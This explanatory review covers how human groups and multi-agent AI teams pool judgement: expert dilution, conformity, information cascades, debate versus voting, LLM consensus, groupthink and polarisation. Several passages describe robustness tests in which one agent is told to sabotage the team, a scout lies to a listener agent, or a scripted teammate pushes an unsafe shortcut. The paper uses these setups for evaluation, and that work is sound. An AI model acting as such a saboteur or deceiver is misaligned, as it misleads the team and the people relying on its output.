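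The people in this experiment never talked to each other. If they had, a solver who could explain her reasoning might have won over more of the others. Amir and colleagues suggest another remedy, in which a crowd proposes solutions and a separate group of experts chooses among them.

Earlier research on human groups broadly agrees. Groups solving letters-to-numbers codes, where they can test each guess, have outperformed the best individuals. When nobody knows which member is the expert, groups usually beat only their average member, but they tend to match the expert when they know who it is. Researchers have recently tested whether AI teams do the same.

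### What AI teams do with an expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* used three exercises from research on human teams. In two of them, a team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht, and the researchers compare its list with one by NASA or the US Coast Guard. In the third, a hidden profile, the team ranks four candidates for student president. Four agents first gave their own opinions, then discussed the task for four rounds and voted. One of them, the expert, had the official reasons for each item's usefulness or all the hidden facts about the candidates.

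The table shows the average error, which is the number of places each item is out of position, added up over the list.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert unknown | Team, expert known | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

A team can fall short of its expert because it fails to identify the expert or because it fails to use what the expert knows. The study measures the first failure by how much the team improves when told who the expert is, and the second by the gap that remains between the team and the expert. On the survival tasks, telling the team closed almost none of the gap. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so discussion itself did little harm, and the loss came from mixing an expert with agents who knew less.

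Knowing who the expert was mattered more when teams ranked candidates for student president. A random ranking of the four candidates has an average error of 5. Teams that did not know who the expert was did worse than that, as can happen with a hidden profile, and teams that knew did only about as well as chance.

The researchers instructed the agents to adopt the expert's complete ranking, to change it only for a clear reason, and to avoid averaging. For the Moon task, they also used a program to search for better wording, and it produced instructions to copy the expert's ranking exactly unless the agents had a very strong reason not to. The group's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, but was still higher than the expert's own error of 13.6.

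One Moon transcript shows how the expert lost influence. Some agents wanted to move a portable heater up the list, but the expert refused because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in heated spacesuits. Another agent said both sides had a point and proposed eighth place as a compromise. A language model classified such moments in 30 conversations per task. Teams whose members compromised more fell further behind the expert (the correlations were 0.55 for the Moon and 0.69 for the student president), and teams that deferred more did better. The pattern on the yacht task was similar but not statistically significant. These are only correlations, although they fit the experiment with four experts.

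### Less clear on ordinary benchmarks

The same study tested teams on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Here "the expert" means whichever model did best on a given question.

| Benchmark | Team, expert unknown | Team, expert known | Strongest model | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
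| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

Teams that did not know which member was the expert scored below the figures in the last column. They still came within two points of their strongest model on every benchmark except MATH-500, where three of the four members were much weaker than the best. But weak members did not always lower the team's score much. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team nearly matched GPT-5, although its three other members scored 15 percent or less.

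The study concludes that failing to use expertise is the main problem. This is convincing for the survival tasks but less so for the benchmarks. Naming the expert closed 80 percent of the gap to the last column on SimpleQA, 75 percent on MATH-500, 55 percent on GPQA Diamond and 41 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. So on at least three of the five benchmarks, not knowing whom to follow was the larger part of the problem. The SimpleQA instructions also described the expert's answer as known to be correct, which makes deference much easier. No user could name the expert for a team, since identifying the best model on each question requires an answer key.

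### Larger teams and a saboteur

The researchers also varied team size on the three ranking tasks. Teams of eight fell further behind their expert than teams of four or two, whether or not they knew who the expert was. The correlations between team size and shortfall ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. If every member moves the ranking a little towards her own view, an expert has less influence among seven others than among three.

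The habit of compromise may also benefit teams by protecting them from sabotage. In another test, no agent was an expert, but one received the worst possible ranking and instructions to ruin the team's result. These teams did only slightly worse than teams without a saboteur. A saboteur and an expert can look alike to the other agents, since each is one agent disagreeing with the rest, so a team that limits the influence of one will tend to limit the other's too. However, the sabotage test had only three runs per condition, and the researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis. They also suspect that agents compromise because developers train them to be agreeable, but they did not compare the models with versions without that training.

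The findings on ranking tasks, sabotage and team size all come from experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. The benchmark teams included stronger models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, alongside some as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models of late 2026 may defer to experts more sensibly. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, its strongest model did far better than its other models, which is some reason to expect improvement.

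### Teams that learn how to work together

Even a team of older models can beat its best member if it has learned how to organise itself. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) formed a team from o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They chose older models because newer ones leave little room for improvement on several of the tests.

The team practised on 15 mathematics competition problems. After each attempt, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed changes to the roles, the order of discussion and who took part in each stage. The researchers kept the ten most useful strategies. On a new problem, the team tried all ten, and o3-mini chose the solution with the best written support.

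| Average on five mathematics and physics benchmarks | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best member | 48.8% |
| Three copies of o3-mini with the learned strategies | 56.0% |
| One agent playing every role, at about the team's budget | 58.7% |
| At least one of three separate answers correct | 59.0% |
| Team | 66.7% |

On one problem, all three agents began with wrong answers. o3-mini had the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude checked the correction. The team then gave the right answer, 3840.

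The 59.0 percent is the ceiling for three attempts, and the team made many more. Pappu and colleagues treat it as a ceiling that a team can pass only by producing something new together, but a single agent can also pass such a ceiling by trying repeatedly. On the 2024 competition problems, a simple vote among ten answers from the best member scored 75.8 percent, above the corresponding ceiling of 73.3. The team's lead of eight points over one agent with a similar budget is better evidence that the team helped. Three copies of o3-mini did much worse with the same strategies, so the team's success seems to depend on having different models.

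A second team, which answered questions on general knowledge and logic, gained less. It produced at least one correct solution for 87.9 percent of the questions but submitted a correct one for only 72.8 percent. A single agent with a similar budget answered 72.1 percent correctly.

Demonstrability may explain the difference. Pappu and colleagues showed ten other models pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong, and recorded how often they picked the right one. Teams tended to gain more over their best member on benchmarks where these models picked correctly more often. The rank correlation was 0.90, but across only eight benchmarks. It may also reflect how well the final answer was chosen more than how well the agents discussed the problem, because a judge selects each team's answer. A judge that can recognise good solutions would raise the score even if the agents had never talked.

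### Scoring an agent as a teammate

All of these studies score whole teams, but *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, from November 2026, scores one member at a time. In each of its benchmark's 240 tasks, a model works with a small team, and one teammate follows a script that creates a problem, such as withholding a fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut. To separate teamwork from ability, the benchmark scores each model only on tasks it can solve alone.

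The best of 18 models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 76.6 out of 100 at its default setting and 82.2 when it reasoned for longer. Models' scores fell by 20 to 47 points when their teammate caused trouble instead of cooperating. The leading models nearly always reported misconduct and refused unsafe shortcuts, but they brought an upset colleague back into the work in only 45 percent of tests. When models failed to take the initiative on a problem that nobody owned, they had shown no sign of noticing it in 88 percent of cases.

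Some of these scores are poor measures of the team's success. When a pushy teammate demanded a particular split of resources, the leading models reached the best joint deal only 14 percent of the time, usually because they gave in. But across all the models, deals reached by giving in were worth 93 percent of the best possible total, slightly more than the 90 percent reached by holding firm.

General ability predicts the overall score very well. Among 17 models, the score's correlation with a public index of capability was 0.92. This is far higher than the 0.28 correlation between people's IQ and their group's performance, but the score measures a member's conduct rather than a group's results. The models also range from very weak to very strong, which raises the correlation. Ability is a poorer guide to choosing among the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest capability index but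 came fourth as a teammate. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were within a point of each other on the index, but Gemini scored 11 points higher for teamwork.

A developer might want to use such scores to pick a team. The benchmark's designers say that someone must first test whether a model's score predicts how much it adds to a team on other tasks, beyond what its general ability would predict.

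## Copying others: conformity, cascades and debate

A group member who hears the others' answers before giving her own may change it for two reasons. She may want to fit in, and say what the others say without believing it. Psychologists call this conformity, or normative influence. Or she may think the others know something she doesn't, which is called informational influence. Informational influence is often sensible, since someone who sees a crowd running out of a building does well to follow. But it can also lead a whole group into a mistake, even if nobody cares about fitting in.

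### Asch's lines

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated male students in groups of seven to nine and asked them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were following Asch's instructions. On 12 of the 18 rounds they unanimously gave a wrong answer, and the real subject, who sat near the end of the row, answered after hearing most of them. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch, and people judging alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. The 123 real subjects followed the majority's error in 36.8 percent of their answers.

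About a quarter of them never gave in, while some gave in nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their classic studies, argues that the usual account plays down how many answers stayed independent.

Interviews revealed both motives. Some subjects quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Others went along to avoid spoiling the results, or to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. Many gave the majority's answer even though they suspected that its members were just following the first speaker.

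Subjects facing one opponent gave wrong answers only 3.6 percent of the time, rising to 13.6 percent with two opponents and 31.8 percent with three, but fifteen opponents had no more effect than three. An ally who gave correct answers cut the errors by three quarters. Errors also fell, to 9 percent, when one person dissented by choosing a line even further from the truth than the majority's. This dissenter gave the subject no evidence for the right answer, so much of the yielding probably came from a reluctance to stand alone.

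The result has held up fairly well. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25 percent. In the paper's own experiment with 210 people in Bern, the rate was 33 percent. Intelligence was not significantly related to yielding, so a group cannot count on its most intelligent members to resist.

Paying people for correct answers helps to separate the two motives. It gives someone who only wants to fit in a reason to say what she sees, but gives someone who trusts the majority a reason to follow it more closely. In Franzen and Mader's experiment, paying one franc per correct answer lowered the error rate from 33 to 25 percent. They also describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people answered eyewitness questions, such as picking a man out of a line-up, after two others had answered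 wrongly. A chance to win $20 roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small and other experiments with payment disagree, but the pattern makes sense because people have more reason to rely on others when they can hardly see the answer themselves.

### How rational people can copy a mistake

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that informational influence alone can mislead a crowd of perfectly rational people. In an information cascade, people reasonably ignore their own evidence and copy those before them.

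Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to adopt a new crop, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has run a small trial that gives the right result 60 percent of the time, independently of the others' trials. Each can see what earlier farmers chose, but not how their trials went. If the odds seem even, the farmer tosses a coin.

1. Ann goes first. She adopts the crop if her trial went well and rejects it otherwise, so her choice reveals her result.
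2. Bob sees Ann adopt. If his trial also went well, he adopts. If it went badly, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees that both have adopted, but her own trial went badly.

If the crop is good, Ann adopts with probability 0.6. Bob then adopts with probability 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8, so the chance that both adopt is 0.48. If the crop is bad, the chance is 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28. Carol's bad result has a probability of 0.4 if the crop is good and 0.6 if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the crop is good is

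(0.48 × 0.4) / (0.48 × 0.4 + 0.28 × 0.6) = 0.192 / 0.360 ≈ 0.53.

Carol should therefore adopt the crop despite her own bad trial. She would also have adopted it after a good trial, so the next farmer learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same decision she did and also adopts the crop, as does everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out, and Carol is in the position Ann was in. The farmers can therefore be taken in pairs. If the crop is good, each new pair starts a correct cascade with probability 0.48, a wrong one with probability 0.28, and neither with probability 0.24. The chance that the crowd ends in a wrong cascade is

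0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48) ≈ 0.37.

Cascades also start quickly. The chance that ten farmers choose without starting one is 0.24⁵, which is less than one in a thousand.

If each person's own trial is correct with probability p, the chance of a correct cascade is p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. The table compares this with the chance, calculated from Condorcet's theorem, that a majority vote is correct when 101 people each follow their own trial.

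| Accuracy of each trial | Correct cascade | Correct vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 58% |
| 60% | 63% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | Over 99.9% |

In a line of 101 farmers whose trials are each 60 percent accurate, the last farmer is right 63 percent of the time, barely more often than if she had ignored everyone else. The farmers have the same 101 results as the voters, but most of those results never affect anyone's choice.

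Better members do not necessarily make a better group. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's trial is 61 percent accurate, slightly better than the rest. Bob will then follow her whatever his own trial showed, and so will everyone else, so they are right 61 percent of the time instead of 63. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced the senior judges' influence on the others.

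But a less rational member can help. If Bob slightly overrates his own trial, he follows it when it conflicts with Ann's choice, instead of tossing a coin. Farmers who know this about him can infer his result from his choice, and those far down the line are then right 66 percent of the time. Bob's fault helps the group, as the scientist's stubbornness does in Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' model.

Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes one more trial that went badly, even one no more reliable than the others, a farmer whose own trial also went badly will stop copying the rest. Conformity, by contrast, can persist even when everyone privately knows better. If farmers could see all the earlier trial results instead of just the choices, they would almost certainly settle on the right answer eventually. AI agents similarly did better on hidden profiles when they passed on facts instead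 of conclusions.

### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory with two urns. Participants each privately saw a draw from one of the urns, then took turns publicly predicting which urn it was, and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early predictions made it rational for later participants to ignore their own draws.

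People copied when the theory says they should, but they may not have reasoned as Carol does. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports a follow-up experiment that found little sign of such reasoning. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better. If people usually rely on their own evidence more than the theory recommends, real cascades should be rarer than the model predicts, and later people should be able to learn more from earlier choices.

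People's private evidence is harder to determine outside the laboratory. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives the example of patients who turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. It also describes an experiment in which people chose songs to download after seeing what others had chosen. Researchers ran several separate markets with the same songs, and the popularity rankings had very little in common, as one would expect if early choices had a large and partly accidental influence.

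### When hearing others improves the estimate

In a cascade, people see only which of two options others chose, and that choice reveals little of what each person knows. A numerical estimate such as "about 900" reveals more, so social influence might do less harm when people share estimates. Two well-known experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether social influence helps.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. The students answered each question five times. Between answers they saw either nothing, the group's average or everyone's estimates. When they saw others' answers, their estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but the collective estimate did not become significantly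 more accurate.

This result is a reason not to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, though the students themselves may still have benefited. By the identity for a crowd's error, if the variance of the estimates falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average member must have become more accurate.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that a crowd's average estimate became more accurate in networks where everyone had equally many neighbours and saw those neighbours' average estimate. They put 1,360 people into online groups of 40 to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. After a first answer, people could revise it twice. For comparison, some networks had one central person connected to everyone, and a control group saw no one else's answers.

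This happened because people with better estimates tended to revise them less. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people estimate 100, 130 and 160. If each moves halfway to the mean of 130, their estimates become 115, 130 and 145, and the mean stays at 130. But if the first person is fairly sure of herself and moves only to 103, the mean falls to 126. The group has then given more weight to the person who knew more, without anyone having to identify her.

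In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person's estimate. Suppose the truth is 100 and the crowd's mean is 130. If everyone moves a fifth of the way towards a central person who says 80, the mean improves to 120. If she says 150, it worsens to 134. A central person can make the mean worse even when she is more accurate than most of the others. For example, if the crowd's mean is 102 and she says 110, she pulls it away from the truth.

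The experiments differ in their questions, their group sizes and what people saw, so they do not directly contradict each other. Becker and colleagues used larger groups, which gave them a better chance of detecting a modest improvement. Their explanation also implies that influence will not help where more confident people are not more accurate.

### Debate among AI agents

In AI research, "multi-agent debate" usually means that several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du and colleagues, 2023) made an influential early case for it. On 100 school mathematics problems, a single copy of the ChatGPT of the time scored 77 percent, and three copies that debated for two rounds scored 85 percent. But a vote among three copies without debate scored 81 percent, so about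 half of the gain may have come from having three answers.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared the two methods on seven benchmarks, using groups of five agents that ran one of two small open-weight models. The table shows the average scores.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
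| Debate with everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate with everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

On average, a vote on the agents' first answers was more accurate than every form of debate, and longer debates lowered accuracy. For Qwen, however, the vote's lead over two rounds of debate among all the agents comes entirely from one benchmark, simple arithmetic. The vote scored 99 percent on it and debate scored 76 percent. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73 percent.

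Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of balls, each standing for an answer. Suppose the urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so it is right 60 percent of the time. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds a ball for that answer. If it reads five answers from agents like itself, on average three will be right, and the urn will then hold nine balls out of fifteen for the right answer, which is still 60 percent. Accuracy may rise or fall in a particular debate, but on average it does not change. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents did stay roughly flat from round to round.

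As the agents read the same answers, their urns also become more alike, so their votes are less independent after the debate than before it. This could explain why debate sometimes lowered the group's score even though its members were no worse on average.

The model assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones, so it shows only that debate needs something that favours the truth, not that argument is useless. Choi and colleagues tested how much such an advantage would help by keeping any correct answer fixed once an agent had given it. Qwen's average rose to between 82 and 84 percent, but this method requires someone who already knows the answers. Two practical versions, which nudged agents towards the previous round's majority, reached at most 76 percent, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than voting.

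Debate beat voting in some tests. Agents given roles such as doctor and psychologist scored up to 84 percent on medical questions after debating, compared with 82 percent by voting. On school mathematics, agents with assigned roles scored at most 89 percent after debating but 94 percent by voting. Earlier research cited by Choi and colleagues found that debating agents often converge on the majority's view even when it is a common misconception.

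These were small models, and later models may argue better. Still, He and colleagues' results suggest that debate helps most when agents hold different facts. It may also help with problems where agents can recognise a correct solution when they see one.

### A thousand agents and an arbitrary choice

Agents can influence each other without giving reasons. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested ten language models on a choice with no right answer. Half the agents in each group started with one option and half with the other. The program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others with their current choices, and asked which option it wanted to support. The prompt didn't tell agents to agree, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

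Similar agents may make the same choice without influencing each other. In a writing workshop run by Anthropic, several agents given no guidance on subject titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". De Marzo and colleagues dealt with such shared preferences by using letters as the options and randomly swapping them. Swapping could not cancel a strong preference, such as the models' tendency to choose "yes" over "no".

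In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 runs. Agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where m is the share of agents who support the first option minus the share who support the second. The number β, the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms that align with each other in a magnet.

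The group's behavior changes at β = 1. Suppose that 60 percent support the first option, so m = 0.2. With β = 1, an agent picks that option about 60 percent of the time, so the majority stays about the same. With β = 3, it picks that option 77 percent of the time, so the majority grows.

Complete agreement requires a stronger force, β, in a larger group. When everyone agrees, each agent still breaks away with a probability of about e^(−2β). The expected number of dissenters among N agents is N times that, which is below one only if β is greater than ½ ln N. For 1,000 agents, β has to be above about 3.5. For most models, β also fell as groups grew, which limited the size of group that could agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, although the last figure rests on a single run at that size. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still above the threshold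 at 1,000 agents.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the supposed limit of 150 to 300 people for a stable group without formal rules. The comparison is weak because people in such groups maintain relationships, while the agents only read a list. As De Marzo told Öz (2026) in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

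Following the majority is useful when a group only needs a shared convention, such as a file format. It is dangerous when one option is wrong, because agents that copy will agree as firmly on a bad choice as on a good one. The University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports that the same researchers later observed groups agreeing completely on wrong decisions.

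The agents' individual preferences may not predict the group's outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction could strengthen an individual bias, create a new one or reverse what the agents preferred on their own. The effect depended on group size but did not change steadily as groups grew, so a developer who tests ten agents cannot assume that a hundred will behave similarly. City St George's, the university of two of the researchers, points out that the biases in this study concern a simple coordination task and are not departures from human values.

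### Whether to believe a lone source

Anthropic warned that agents that believe lone reports more readily would be easier to deceive. It also tested how well agents detect a liar. A listener agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out because the lies would eventually contradict honest reports.

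As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 percent. The comparison was a simple rule of ignoring a scout as soon as contradictions with two others expose it. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible performance, but many listeners kept trusting a source they had enough evidence to reject.

On hidden profiles, agents need to trust a lone report more, not less. Suppose that half of all lone reports are decisive facts and half are lies, and that an agent believes any lone report with probability t. It will be right in a fraction t of the first cases and 1 − t of the second. Its average is

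½t + ½(1 − t) = 50 percent,

whatever the value of t. More scepticism protects the agent from liars but makes it ignore more honest witnesses, and more trust does the reverse.

An agent can do better only by treating the two kinds of report differently. In the scout test, other sources contradict the false report itself. In a hidden profile, the lone fact conflicts only with the group's conclusion. The other members haven't seen that fact, but they have no evidence against it. An agent can therefore often tell the cases apart by asking whether anyone knows the report to be false, or by remembering who has been wrong before. Mythos 5 scored about 85 percent on both tests, so a capable model can reject false reports without also dismissing true ones that conflict with the group's view.

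## Groupthink, polarisation and mobs

People often use "groupthink", "polarisation" and "mob mentality" as if they meant the same thing, but they describe different failures.

- Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's name for poor decisions that result from a close group's wish to agree.
- Group polarisation is a change of opinion. After a discussion, members hold a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards.
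- Mob behaviour is what happens when a crowd does something, such as rioting, that most of its members would not do alone.

A committee can show groupthink even when it chooses a very timid plan, a group that has become more extreme may still be right, and a riot can start without any discussion.

### Janis and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 President Kennedy and his advisers sent about 1,400 Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. Janis wanted to know how such able people could have approved the plan. He compared the invasion with other American failures, including the neglected defence of Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the escalation of the Vietnam War.

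His main contrast was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which Kennedy and many of the same advisers weighed several options before choosing a naval blockade. The members had hardly changed, so their ability cannot explain the difference, though they may have learned from the earlier fiasco.

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviews the theory and its tests. Janis thought groupthink most likely in a cohesive group, especially one that is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who promotes a favourite option, and has no methodical way of making decisions. He later added three more conditions: similar members, high stress and low self-esteem. He also listed eight symptoms:

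- Members overrate the group. They think that it cannot fail and that its cause is moral.
- They close their minds, by explaining away warnings and stereotyping opponents.
- They press for agreement. They keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent, put pressure on dissenters, and act as "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information.

In Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs, the historian Arthur Schlesinger had serious doubts but censored himself, saying little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy acted as a mindguard by telling Schlesinger to stop pressing his doubts.

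According to an article in The Psychologist, the theory predicts that a group affected by groupthink will discuss only a few options, ignore new information about the risks of its choice, make little use of experts and prepare no contingency plans.

### Which parts of the theory held up

Janis built his theory from cases that he chose himself, and he knew how each had ended. Philip Tetlock tested the theory more systematically in 1979 by analysing public statements by the leaders in Janis's cases. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more than the other leaders did. The theory also predicts that they would speak more negatively about their opponents, but they did not. Public statements are an imperfect guide to private meetings, since a leader may simplify an issue in a speech after a careful debate.

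In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues compared historians' descriptions of ten decisions with profiles of a textbook case of groupthink and a textbook case of careful decision-making. They confirmed Janis's classification of his own cases, but two of the three other decisions he had suggested as possible cases of groupthink did not fit. In Clark McCauley's account of the Cuban missile crisis, the advisers quickly agreed that they needed a tough military response, which he counted as groupthink, and deliberated carefully only about which one to choose.

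Laboratory studies tested the conditions separately. In one, groups playing school administrators decided what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Each member had some facts that the others lacked. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used less of the available information. In another study, groups whose leader announced a preference early tended to adopt it, but members with directive leaders agreed less with the decision in private. Their public agreement looks more like the conformity of Asch's subjects than persuasion.

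Esser's review covers 11 laboratory studies as well as the historical research:

| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak link or none | Two studies found no effect, one an opposite effect, four weak or mixed support |
| Directive leader | Among the best predictors | Four studies supported it, one was mixed |
| No methodical procedure | Strong link, together with other faults of organisation | Three studies supported it, one found no effect |
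| Isolation from outsiders | Among the best predictors | One study, with mixed results |

Cohesion, which Janis considered the most important condition for groupthink, has the weakest support. In one experiment, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends. A meta-analysis of nine studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though cohesion may do harm in large groups whose members are held together by liking each other rather than by commitment to the task.

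Defenders reply that the experiments did not create the right kind of cohesion, since telling strangers that they have compatible personalities may not make them see themselves as a group. They also argue that groupthink is a syndrome, so a group can have it without showing every symptom. The critics Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued instead that a study supports the theory only if all its elements appear.

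Their standard seems too strict, since a group without an enemy cannot stereotype one. But defending groupthink as a syndrome makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any bad decision will show a few of the symptoms. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking met five of Janis's seven conditions and showed none of the symptoms. Researchers who studied the case gave most of the credit to the jury's methodical procedure. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, writes that only a few of the model's 24 variables have been adequately tested. The evidence supports a narrower theory that groups decide badly when a leader pushes an option and no procedure forces them to consider others.

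### How discussion makes opinions more extreme

In a typical experiment on group polarisation, people rate their opinions privately, discuss the issue until they agree on a group rating, and then rate their opinions privately again. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni did this with French school students, who began with a mildly favourable view of President de Gaulle and a mildly unfavourable view of Americans. Both views became stronger after discussion, but by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

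*The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a similar result from a "Deliberation Day" in Colorado. After discussing three political issues, liberal participants moved further left and conservative participants further right.

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarisation. One is that members hear new arguments. People who lean the same way mostly know arguments for the same side, but not all the same ones, so each leaves the discussion with more reasons for her view. The other is social comparison. People like to see themselves as holding the approved view at least as firmly as their peers, so someone who finds the others equally committed adopts a more extreme position.

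If arguments cause polarisation, people should shift when they read others' reasons without learning their positions, but if comparison causes it, learning the positions should be enough. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the evidence in 1986 and found support for both explanations, with larger effects for arguments.

If new arguments cause the shift, becoming more extreme can be perfectly rational. Suppose that three investigators start with even odds on whether a suspect is guilty, and that each then finds separate evidence that makes guilt 70 percent likely. Each has odds of 7 to 3. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are

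(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1,

so after sharing it they should all be about 93 percent sure. Averaging their opinions would have left the group at 70 percent. But if all three had read the same report, 70 percent would still be right and any increase in confidence would be a mistake. A shift caused by comparison is a mistake in either case, because it reflects no new evidence about the suspect.

### Do AI groups polarise?

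"Polarisation" can also mean that a population splits into opposing camps, and studies of AI agents do not always distinguish the two meanings. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) measures polarisation as the average distance of agents' views from neutral, on a scale from −2 to +2. A group whose members are all at +2 therefore gets the same score as one split equally between +2 and −2.

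*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) repeated the design of the human experiment with AI agents and found no group polarisation. In the version with the widest spread, members started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which lean positive. A human group would be expected to end at a more extreme position, but the agents' agreed position moved 0.58 points towards the centre. Getting agents to express their values made them discuss more but did not make them more extreme.

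*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) also found that AI groups did not split into camps. Agents that started neutral still held nearly identical opinions after 30 rounds. The researchers tried to provoke a split by having agents attend only to their most compelling peers, and by making them favour views close to their own, but no population split.

The same study gave ten agents firm opposing views and ran them for 20 rounds, with and without discussion. The comparison matters because the agents' views may drift even without discussion.

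| Model | Typical change of opinion with discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

A fifth of the Claude agents switched sides during discussion, and none did without discussion. Among GPT-4.1 agents, discussion did not increase the share that switched. So how easily a group gives up its disagreements depends heavily on the model.

Agents can agree without finding a middle position. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), agents that started in two opposed camps always ended up agreeing with the statement under discussion, whether it was worded positively or negatively. They seem to have favoured saying yes rather than either side of the issue. The wording decided the outcome, whereas group polarisation in people follows the members' initial leaning.

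Other simulations have produced different results. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites studies in which networked agents developed echo chambers and human-like polarisation. Whether agents hear the whole group or only some neighbours may matter, as it does for people.

The human explanations probably apply only partly to AI groups. Copies of one model draw on much the same arguments, so they have few new ones to give each other. Social comparison depends on wanting to look good to one's peers, and an agent with no lasting reputation has little reason to want that, although it may imitate people who do. AI groups typically seem to fail by agreeing too much, as they did when teams diluted their expert's opinion by averaging it with the others'. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports the same tendency, so AI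 agents may be poor stand-ins for people in simulated juries or committees.

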